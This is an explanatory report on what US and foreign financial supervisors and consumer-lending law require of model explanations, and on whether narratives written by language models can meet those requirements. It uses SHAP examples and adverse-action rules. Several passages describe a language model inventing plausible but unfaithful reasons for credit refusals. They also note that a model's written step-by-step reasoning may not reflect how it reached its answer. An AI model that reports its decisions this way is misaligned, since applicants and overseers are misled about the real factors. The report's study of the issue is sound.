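# What Financial Supervisors Require of Model Explanations, and Whether Narratives Written by Language Models Qualify

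## How a model's decision is explained, and who needs the explanation

Banks and other lenders use statistical models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and related models to flag customers whose transactions resemble money laundering. Financial law requires them to explain what they do with the results. Employees traditionally wrote these explanations, or software assembled them from a fixed list of reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them in fluent prose fitted to each case. A *generated narrative* is any prose a language model writes to explain a decision, whether a model, a rule system or a person made the decision.

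Many duties to explain decisions are older than language models. Whether a generated narrative can fulfill one of them depends on who will read it and what information the language model had when writing it.

### One refusal, three accounts

In an invented case, a woman applies to a US bank for a car loan. The bank's credit model estimates her probability of default at 35%, and the bank refuses her because its limit is 20%. The refusal can require three explanations, each for a different reader and on a different subject.

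Validators inside the bank have to judge the model as a whole, and supervisors may examine how well they did it. US banking agencies set out this work in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026). Its central idea is effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Validators assess whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its use (conceptual soundness) and compare its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis). For example, if the model gave a group of borrowers a 10% chance of default, they check whether about one in ten defaulted. The results help the bank decide whether to keep the model, limit its use, recalibrate it or rebuild it.

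The applicant wants to know about her own case. US law entitles her to the principal reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, gives its official reading of the notice rule in *Comment for 1002.9*, which requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". She can use them to spot an error in her file, contest the decision, or change something and apply again. Specialists call that last option recourse.

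In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) describe the difference between these two readers as one between global and local explanation. A global explanation covers a model's general behaviour, and a local one identifies the inputs that drove a single output. Neither can replace the other, because a chart of the inputs that matter most across 40,000 loans doesn't help the woman with the car loan, and a validator can learn almost nothing from a list of the factors that counted most against her about whether the bank trained the model on suitable data.

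Suppose that her current account also shows large cash deposits that are moved to a foreign account within a day. The bank may then have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The report includes a written narrative of the facts about the customer's conduct. According to ABA Banking Journal (2019), a trade publication, the narrative should cover who is acting, through what instruments, when, where and how, and why the bank finds the activity suspicious. "Our monitoring model scored the account at 0.93" would give an investigator nothing to pursue. Law enforcement agencies rely on these narratives in their investigations, according to FinCEN's *SAR Narrative Guidance Package*. *SAR Quality Guidance*, an appendix to the manual that US bank examiners use, adds that the reports have often helped to start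 or support major cases, and that agencies also search them for emerging patterns of crime.

The applicant must never learn of this report. The confidentiality terms in the official form, *Bank Secrecy Act Suspicious Activity Report (BSA-SAR)*, also cover any information that would reveal that a report exists. Software that drafts her refusal letter from everything in the bank's files could therefore break the law by including such information.

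### From inputs to a refusal

A credit model is a function that developers fit to past loans. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, built theirs from 39,239 loans made through LendingClub, a US online lender. Each record holds 24 inputs, such as annual income, loan amount and the ratio of debt to income, along with the outcome: 1 if the lender wrote the loan off, 0 if the borrower repaid it. Fitting produces a function that turns a new applicant's inputs into a probability of default, *p*. In logistic regression, a long-established method in credit scoring, the function has this form:

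log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Each *x* is an input and each β is a weight. The left side is the log-odds of default, which is zero when default and repayment are equally likely and negative when repayment is more likely. The log-odds scale is convenient because the inputs' contributions add up on it, but not on the probability scale.

The model produces only a probability. The lender sets the threshold that turns it into an approval or a refusal. Two lenders could use the same model with different thresholds and reach different decisions about the same applicant, so explaining the probability only partly explains a refusal.

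### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough that its own structure shows how it reached a result. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such models as constrained in form, which may mean that they use few inputs, add up separate effects, or allow an input to push the result in only one direction. Short decision trees and logistic regressions with a few inputs are examples. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can follow even a linear model when hundreds of inputs matter, although every weight is visible.

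Geng and colleagues also trained a model with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Nobody can find the reason for a particular refusal by inspecting such a model. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate calculation, run afterward, to approximate how the model treated a case. Rudin objects to this approach. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where.

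The post-hoc method that dominates the field is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. SHAP is a feature attribution method: it assigns each input a signed share of the model's output for one case. The shares satisfy

f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ

where f(x) is the model's output for this applicant, φ₀ is the output one would expect before knowing anything about her, and each φᵢ is the amount by which input *i* moves the output up or down.

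The refused car loan serves as an example here, with invented figures. The bank's model is a logistic regression with four inputs, and its base value φ₀ is −2.20 in log-odds, or a default probability of about 10%. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, each share is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

| Factor (invented) | Applicant | Average | Weight | Share of log-odds |
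|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances, % of credit limit | 85 | 40 | +0.02 | +0.90 |
| Debt payments, % of income | 45 | 30 | +0.04 | +0.60 |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | 0.4 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 6 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The shares add up to +1.60, which brings the total from −2.20 to −0.60, a probability of 35%. Her card balances raised her risk the most, and her ten years in one job lowered it slightly. With average card balances and everything else unchanged, she would have scored 18%, below the 20% limit, and passed. An average value for any one of the other three factors would have left her above the limit.

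The ranking depends on the baseline from which contributions are measured. Geng and colleagues multiply each weight in their own logistic regression by the applicant's raw value, which measures contributions from zero instead of from the average. For the invented applicant, this gives debt payments +1.80 and card balances +1.70, which reverses the top two. Both calculations are exact. The "most important reason" named in a letter therefore depends on which baseline was used, and the letter usually doesn't mention it.

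With an XGBoost model the calculation is harder, because the effect of one input can depend on another. High card balances might matter a great deal for someone who has missed payments and very little for someone who has not. SHAP deals with this by revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time and recording how the expected output changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders, of which four inputs allow 24. In symbols,

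φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes *i*, and v(S) is the expected output given only the inputs in S. The formula comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Lundberg and Lee prove that it is the only additive division in which the shares sum to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input counts for more. The shares can have the right total even if some of them are wrong, and researchers have measured several faults in attribution methods.

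LIME, the older method of Ribeiro and colleagues, randomly changes one applicant's inputs, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a simple model to the results, with the versions closest to the original counting most. The simple model's weights describe how the original model behaves near that applicant. Unlike SHAP values, they need not add up to the original model's output.

### From attribution table to generated narrative

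Few applicants could understand a number like "+0.90", so the usual remedy is to pass the numbers to a language model. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) start from a table with one row per input. Each row gives the input's name, description, SHAP value, value in this case and average value across all cases. The rows are sorted by absolute SHAP value, largest first. A program then inserts the table into a prompt (the instructions and data that a language model receives), and the language model returns prose.

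*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) prints such a prompt in full. It contains a description of the data, a short explanation of SHAP values, the applicant's details beside the averages for accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the threshold, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. The language model must address the applicant in at most 250 words, give the rank and direction of each factor but not its SHAP value, and say what the applicant should do next.

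One applicant in a set of German loan records from the 1970s had a predicted risk of 70%, against a threshold of 25%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a narrative explaining this result. Consistent with the table, it lists the length of the loan first (48 months, compared with an average of about 18 for accepted applicants) and a low current-account balance second, and it counts the applicant's credit history in their favour.

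Other parts of the letter do not come from the SHAP values. According to the narrative, a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" and so raised concerns about repayment. SHAP gives only the size and direction of each feature's effect, so the language model added this rationale from its general knowledge of lending. The letter also advises a shorter loan and a smaller sum. This advice is based on comparisons with accepted applicants, because the pipeline does not rerun the credit model on a changed application to see whether the decision would change.

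### What the language model has to work from

In the pipeline above, the language model rewords reasons that another method has computed. Geng and colleagues call this role the translator. Their prompt lists the inputs in order of importance and tells the model not to reorder them, even if credit expertise would suggest a different order. Anyone with the original list can check the output against it.

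Their "autonomous explainer" works without the list. Its prompt contains the borrower's details, the predicted probability, and a request to name the inputs that most likely contributed. The probability is the only part of the prompt that comes from the credit model. The language model has to infer the reasons using only what usually matters in lending and any worked examples in the prompt. For the invented applicant, it might well name a short credit history, which her bank's model does not use.

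In a third arrangement, there is no separate credit model. The language model reads the application, recommends refusal and then gives its reasons, or it writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. There is no attribution table unless someone computes one, so the stated reasons have to be tested against the language model's own behaviour. Language models' accuracy at rewording a list of reasons is weak evidence that they can infer missing reasons, and even weaker evidence that they accurately report the reasons for their own decisions.

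### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either without the other. If the bank's letter said the woman was refused because of her short credit history, but the model never used the length of her history, she and most loan officers would still find the letter plausible, and she might wait a year for her history to lengthen. The CFPB's commentary covers the reverse case, a faithful reason that sounds odd. It requires a lender to disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" if the system scored it, even if the factor's link to creditworthiness is unclear.

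Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. A loan officer who approves a well-written letter has confirmed only that it is plausible. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

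The definition does not fully settle what counts as a match. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the prediction changes. If either of two inputs is enough for a refusal, an explanation that names only one of them passes the first test and fails the second.

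A second model can also reproduce a model's predictions without using the same factors. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions, but it would attribute them to a factor the original never used. This difference matters legally for a refused borrower, because the CFPB's wording refers to the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

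A generated narrative that rewords an attribution table is faithful only if the text matches the table and the table matches the model. Researchers usually check the text against the table by comparing rank, sign and value. In the invented case, a letter would get the rank wrong if it put debt payments ahead of card balances, the sign wrong if it counted the applicant's ten years of employment against her, and the value wrong if it gave her card balances as 58% of the limit. This kind of check assumes, as He and Martens note, that the table is fully faithful to the model. A letter can therefore pass every comparison and still misreport the decision if the table is wrong.

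When the language model made the decision itself, a different check is needed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If a language model attributes a refusal to the applicant's card balances, people who have read that reason should predict its answer for the same applicant with her cards paid off more accurately than people who haven't.

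## What bank supervisors ask a bank to understand about its models

Until 2026, US bank supervisors used guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which now describes effective challenge, conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis.

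Under SR 26-2, a bank should know what its models assume, where they are likely to fail and how much of its business depends on them. The agencies don't expect anyone at the bank to be able to explain an individual decision, and the word "explainability" doesn't appear in the guidance.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues described the model risk booklet of the *Comptroller's Handbook*, the OCC's manual for its examiners, while it was still in force. The booklet defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff can reasonably understand an AI system's decision processes and outcomes. Examiners had to assess whether a bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the bank was supposed to decide whether the model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change to SR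 26-2, lists the booklet among the texts withdrawn the same day, along with a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. SR 26-2 has no equivalent to the booklet's provisions on explainability.

### Which models count, and how much

The agencies define a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition among the main changes from 2011. The word "complex" is new, and the agencies don't say how complex a method has to be. A bank could argue that a logistic regression with four inputs, like the one in the invented car-loan case, isn't complex, but it would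 be unwise to rely on that argument for a model that decides who gets a loan.

How closely a bank should examine a model depends on several properties, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define separately:

- *Inherent risk* comes from the model itself: its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
- *Exposure* is how much the bank's decisions depend on the output. A bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio, for example.
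- *Purpose* is what the model is for. Models that serve a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk generally count as riskier.
- *Materiality* combines exposure and purpose.

Suppose a bank uses XGBoost to build two models, one that approves $4 billion of car loans a year and one that predicts which customers will open a marketing email. Their inherent risk may be about the same, since nobody can interpret either of them, but the loan model is far more material. It warrants full validation, while for the email model the bank might only need to record that it exists and watch for changes that would make it more material.

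The agencies also want banks to look at models together. If the models used to approve loans and to set reserves for losses both draw income figures from the same faulty database, one error affects both approvals and reserves. An accurate model can still be risky if someone misuses it, for instance by applying one built on car loans to small businesses.

### What validators check

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. An urgent business need can justify using the model sooner, but the bank should then tell the people involved about the model's limitations and consider extra controls, such as limits on its use. The agencies care more about the rigour of the review than about where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A language model could help draft a validator's report, but effective challenge still needs a person with the standing to get the bank's model changed.

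Validators can judge the conceptual soundness of a logistic regression by inspecting its theory directly. In the car-loan model, each missed payment adds 0.50 to the log-odds of default, and a validator can ask whether the sign and size of that weight make sense. An XGBoost model has no such weights. The agencies accept that evaluating the theory may not be practical for every model, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. A validator might average the sizes of SHAP values over thousands of loans to see which inputs matter most, or compare the model's predictions with those of a simpler one.

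This passage is the closest SR 26-2 comes to requiring explanation, but the word "or" makes the requirement weak. If nobody can explain a model, a bank could still validate it by showing that its predictions track those of a model people understand. But two models can agree on most cases while relying on different factors, as Rudin's example of rearrest prediction illustrates. Benchmarking is good at catching strange predictions but much worse at catching ordinary ones made for bad reasons.

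Outcomes analysis has limits of its own. Suppose that a model gives each of 200 borrowers a 10% chance of default. If the model is right and the defaults are independent, the expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

Anything from 12 to 28 defaults would therefore be unremarkable. With 20,000 borrowers, the same calculation gives a range of about 1,917 to 2,083 defaults, or 9.6% to 10.4%, which is a much stricter test. Real defaults are not independent, because a recession pushes many borrowers into default at once, so the true ranges are wider.

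A second problem, which more data doesn't solve, is that a bank only observes repayment on loans it makes. Its own records will never show whether the woman it refused would have repaid. Data from other lenders can help, but only for refused applicants who got a loan elsewhere. If a model refuses people for a bad reason, the error can persist for years without showing up in the results.

In *Applying existing AI/ML model risk management guidance*, Google, which sells AI services to banks, argues that extensive testing of outcomes should be the main evidence that a model is sound. It says explainability is useful for understanding specific outputs but may not be enough to judge the whole model. That is right, because explaining individual outputs, however many, doesn't validate the model. The argument for relying mainly on outcome testing is stronger for fraud detection, where the bank often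 learns fairly soon whether an alert was correct, than for credit, where the bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

After validation, the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's products, customers and markets change. If performance declines, the bank can adjust the output by hand (an "overlay") instead of recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

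All of this also applies to models that a bank buys, even though the vendor may withhold the code, data or method. The bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and should document and justify any customisation. Supervisors differ on what should happen if the bank can't reach that understanding. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, SR 11-7 allowed for more reliance on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. Japan's supervisor accepts validation based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is the strictest and requires a firm to treat a third-party model that it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose.

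US policy on vendors is also changing. In September 2026, the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance on third-party risk (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the comment period. Few banks build their own language models, so the final guidance may matter more for generated narratives than SR 26-2 does.

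### How binding the guidance is

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model cannot criticize the bank just for departing from SR 26-2. The examiner can act if the model has produced dangerous losses or led the bank to break lending law, but those consequences may come to light long after the bank decided to skip validation.

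The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies expect smaller banks to rely on their own governance, unless they use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already said in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She is concerned that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

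### The exclusion of generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (footnote 3). It still covers other kinds of AI. The bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything excluded.

On a plain reading, the definition and the footnote together treat parts of the car loan refusal differently, as follows.

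| Part of the process | Within SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit model that estimates default | Yes | It uses statistical theory to produce an estimate |
| SHAP calculation that ranks the factors | Probably | It produces numbers from data, but a bank may treat it as part of the credit model |
| Software that picks reasons from a fixed list | No | It follows deterministic rules |
| Language model that turns the ranking into a letter | No | It is generative AI |
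| Language model that makes the credit decision itself | No | It is generative AI |

Under this guidance, a bank gains little by swapping a template for a generated letter, because both fall outside it (third and fourth rows). The last row is more troubling, because a bank that replaced its logistic regression with a language model would move its most material model outside the guidance and also make it harder to understand. The agencies excluded language models because the technology is changing quickly, which would normally be a reason to scrutinize such a decision more closely.

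Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, further explained the change in a speech published shortly afterward (Federal Reserve, 2026). She said that supervisors had expanded the scope of the old guidance over time, and that the agencies had now clarified that it does not apply to generative or agentic AI. She expects other risk-management and governance practices to support adoption of these tools in ways that encourage innovation. She also asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, which suggests that the Fed hasn't decided.

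Bankers have read the exclusion in different ways. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that it leaves banks to solve a set of problems themselves, above all about agentic AI. A later article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, disputes the common view that regulators are stepping back and argues that the technology is moving too fast for any fixed framework. The text of the footnote favours the second reading, since it assigns the job to the bank's own governance. In practice, the two readings may differ little. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a trade publication for compliance staff, warns about the "orphan", a tool that the bank has marked as outside model risk management and no other department has taken responsibility for.

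In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The request does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

On 4 November the OCC, acting on its own, issued a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence under a recent executive order. The framework covers uses from fraud detection to credit decisions. The OCC (2026) notes that it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, so it partly fills the gap that SR 26-2 left.

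Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework. Explainability is one of several factors that a bank may weigh when it classifies a use, along with reversibility, autonomy and the effect on customers. Principles from model risk management "may be instructive" for validating these systems, with adjustments because their output can vary and vendors may update them continuously. The framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks, so it too is a guide to what examiners might ask.

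A language model that writes refusal letters falls between the OCC's two examples. It doesn't move money or make decisions, but it gives customers the reasons that the law requires. A bank using the framework would have to decide whether an employee approves each letter before it goes out (a human "in the loop") or monitors the system and can step in (a human "on the loop"). The bank can legitimately consider the number of letters when making that choice.

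Bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### The case for accepting less explanation

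The most developed argument for relaxing explanation requirements comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors. In a September 2025 paper for the institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the US texts that have since been withdrawn. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. Most implied it by requiring things that are hard to do without it, such as having boards question models and developers document their logic.

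These demands are hard to apply to complex models. Under most guidelines, more complex models get higher risk ratings, which bring stricter requirements. The models that are hardest to explain therefore face the strongest demands for explanation, which the paper calls somewhat ironic. The guidelines also prescribe steps for a bank to take when a model changes, but some AI models update themselves as new data arrive, and it is unclear which updates count as a change. About half the firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

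The paper lists five limitations of explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME. Their explanations may be inaccurate and may not hold for a wider population. They may also change drastically after a small change in the data, so that two applicants whose incomes differ by $100 receive different main reasons. There is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading one can look plausible. The paper suggests that banks may need to use several methods. That would meet the needs of different readers, but if the methods disagree, nobody can show which is right without an accepted measure.

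Language models are even harder to explain. They have billions of parameters, and they choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different text. Their makers often disclose little about the training data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that partially traced the steps between a prompt and the response, but they treat it as a limited view of how the model works. They also warn against relying on the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because it may resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. They conclude that the lack of explainability may limit language models to low-risk activities.

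That conclusion is convincing for a language model that makes credit decisions, but less so for one that only rewords a list of reasons. A bank doesn't need to know why the language model chose one phrase over another if it can check each letter against the list. The paper treats the opacity of language models as a single problem, but separating the two cases helps when assessing generated narratives.

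The authors propose a standard with several stages. For critical activities, supervisors could require models that are explainable by design, or at least sufficiently informative explanation techniques. A developer who wants to use a more complex model would have to justify it, for example by showing how much better it performs than simpler models across a variety of scenarios. In the last stage, which is controversial, supervisors could waive part of the explainability standard for a model that performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than traditional ones. The authors argue that forbidding such models could lead to poorer risk management at banks and poorer service for customers.

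A waiver would require the gap in explainability to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. The bank might also have to test the model's stability frequently, bring in outside testers, monitor its outputs and strengthen human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers could halt the model in extreme situations. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests that supervisors could compromise by allowing complex models only for certain exposures, or by setting a higher floor for the capital requirements the models produce.

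One objection is that the bargain may bring little improvement in performance. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute argued in 2023 that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones. Rudin goes further and considers the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data made up of meaningful, well-structured inputs, which describes most credit files. Strictly enforcing the requirement to prove better performance would address this objection, because many waivers would then fail at the first step.

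A more serious problem is that the safeguards don't detect the errors that explanations are meant to reveal. A stability test shows whether a model gives the same answer to the same applicant. A model that marks people down for a factor unrelated to repayment will do so consistently and pass. The bank also can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so even "unambiguously better" performance describes only the people it approved. International guidance for insurers, which the paper summarises, includes a more cautious option, in which a firm could use complex models only to challenge and refine a simpler one that makes the decisions.

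On balance, the waiver makes sense where feedback comes quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse, as with many fraud alerts. It makes much less sense for refusing credit. A supervisor's waiver also wouldn't remove any duty under consumer law to give an applicant reasons.

### Model guidance outside the United States

In contrast, supervisors elsewhere have mostly named explainability directly and brought AI into their guidance. The contrast is sharpest in Britain, where the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles on model risk, SS1/23, in May 2023. They took effect a year later for banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models. The PRA counts a lack of explainability as one source of model complexity, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. It also expects banks to communicate a model's merits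 and limitations to its users. The PRA doesn't explicitly mention generated text, but its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, whereas the US agencies require quantitative estimates. It is therefore harder for a British bank than for a US one to argue that a language model that writes letters isn't a model.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) included explainability in its 2023 draft of Guideline E-23, under which validators would have to ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand a model. The final guideline, published in September 2025, expressly covers AI methods and takes effect on 1 May 2027.

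The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, warns in its Guidance 08/2024 that nobody can critically assess a result that they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. When a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself, FINMA looked more closely at what drives the application's results and how the application behaves under different conditions. A well-written letter would not satisfy that kind of review, because it describes one result under one set of conditions.

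Supervisors in Singapore and Hong Kong have dealt most directly with generative AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reported in 2024 that the industry lacked established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI, and that for some new uses banks would struggle to find correct answers to test against. Finding correct answers is easier for narratives that reword an attribution table, since the table supplies them. In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk that would cover generative AI and AI agents. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has asked banks for an appropriate level of explainability since 2019. In August 2024 it issued a further circular on generative AI in dealings with customers, telling banks to keep a person in the loop during the early stage of deployment. Of all these texts, this circular applies most directly to a generated refusal letter, and it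 relies on human review to catch errors.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, consulted on a draft set of common AI practices until 22 July 2026. InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* reports that Bowman invited firms to point out where the draft might be too rigid.

Written guidance also leaves supervisors dependent on what a bank chooses to show them, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that many supervisors will need new skills to judge it. In Project Noor, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements is working with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA to give supervisors their own explanation tools, so that they can examine a firm's AI model without relying on the firm's account of it.

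## What a United States lender must tell a refused applicant

The woman who applied for the car loan has a right to an explanation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), not under guidance on model risk. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and began requiring lenders to give reasons for refusals. Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the CFPB took over in 2011, sets out the details.

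A lender must give a refused applicant its reasons however it reached the decision, but it can comply with a letter that names three or four factors without explaining any of them.

### Who must give notice, and when

The duty falls on creditors. According to the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, creditors include everyone who takes part in the credit decision. A company that plans to buy the loan can count as a creditor if it influences the decision by indicating whether it will buy. A car dealer that only forwards applications doesn't have to send notices, but it still must not discriminate. The rules cover business loans as well as personal ones.

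A refusal is one kind of "adverse action". Others include closing an account, changing its terms for the worse and refusing to raise a credit limit, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022).

Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a refusal to be in writing. The notice must state the decision, name the lender and its federal regulator, and include a set statement about discrimination. It must also either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. The lender must answer such a request within 30 days. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

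The statement of reasons must "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". Regulation B doesn't define either term, but it gives two examples of inadequate statements: that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards, and that she didn't reach a qualifying score. In the car-loan case, the bank could not write only that her estimated risk of default was 35% and its limit is 20%. That would be true, and it is how the bank decided, but she would not learn what raised the estimate. The bank also could not call her application incomplete if it had enough information to decide.

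### Two purposes

A federal appeals court wrote in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983) that the notice requirements had "twin goals of consumer protection and education". They protect consumers because lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. According to a 1976 Senate report, the reasons would also educate applicants, helping them improve their credit or correct a lender who had relied on wrong information. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives examples of useful reasons, such as a recent job change or overstretched finances.

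A generated narrative could serve the second purpose well, because people understand prose more easily than a list of codes. But deterrence works only if the lender has to find and disclose its real reasons. A language model can write a respectable explanation for almost any refusal, so a lender that relied on one without checking it would feel little of the pressure that Congress intended.

### The nine comments on specific reasons

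The official comments carry more weight than ordinary guidance, because the Act protects a lender from civil liability if it follows them in good faith. Nine of them interpret the requirement for specific reasons:

- *Comment 1, number.* The lender must disclose the principal reasons. There is no fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- *Comment 2, source.* The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
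- *Comment 3, description.* The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- *Comment 4, credit scoring.* If a scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons may relate only to factors in that system, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason, however odd it looks.
- *Comment 5, method.* The lender can choose its own method for selecting reasons from a scoring system, as long as the results are substantially similar to those of either of two example methods.
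- *Comment 6, judgmental systems.* If a person decided, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed.
- *Comment 7, combined systems.* If the lender uses both scoring and human judgment, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. They must come from both parts if her score fell in a grey zone and a person then refused her.
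- *Comment 8, automatic denial.* If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.
- *Comment 9, credit reports.* Telling the applicant that the lender used her credit report is not enough. If it refused her because of late payments on the report, it must say so.

Software that writes letters from the whole file could violate Comment 7 by citing a reason the lender didn't use. Suppose the woman's score had passed, but a loan officer had then refused her because she had only recently moved to the area. The letter would have to give that reason and leave out her card balances, unless the officer had also considered them. A language model given both the scores and the officer's notes might well mention the balances, since they look like a good reason for a refusal.

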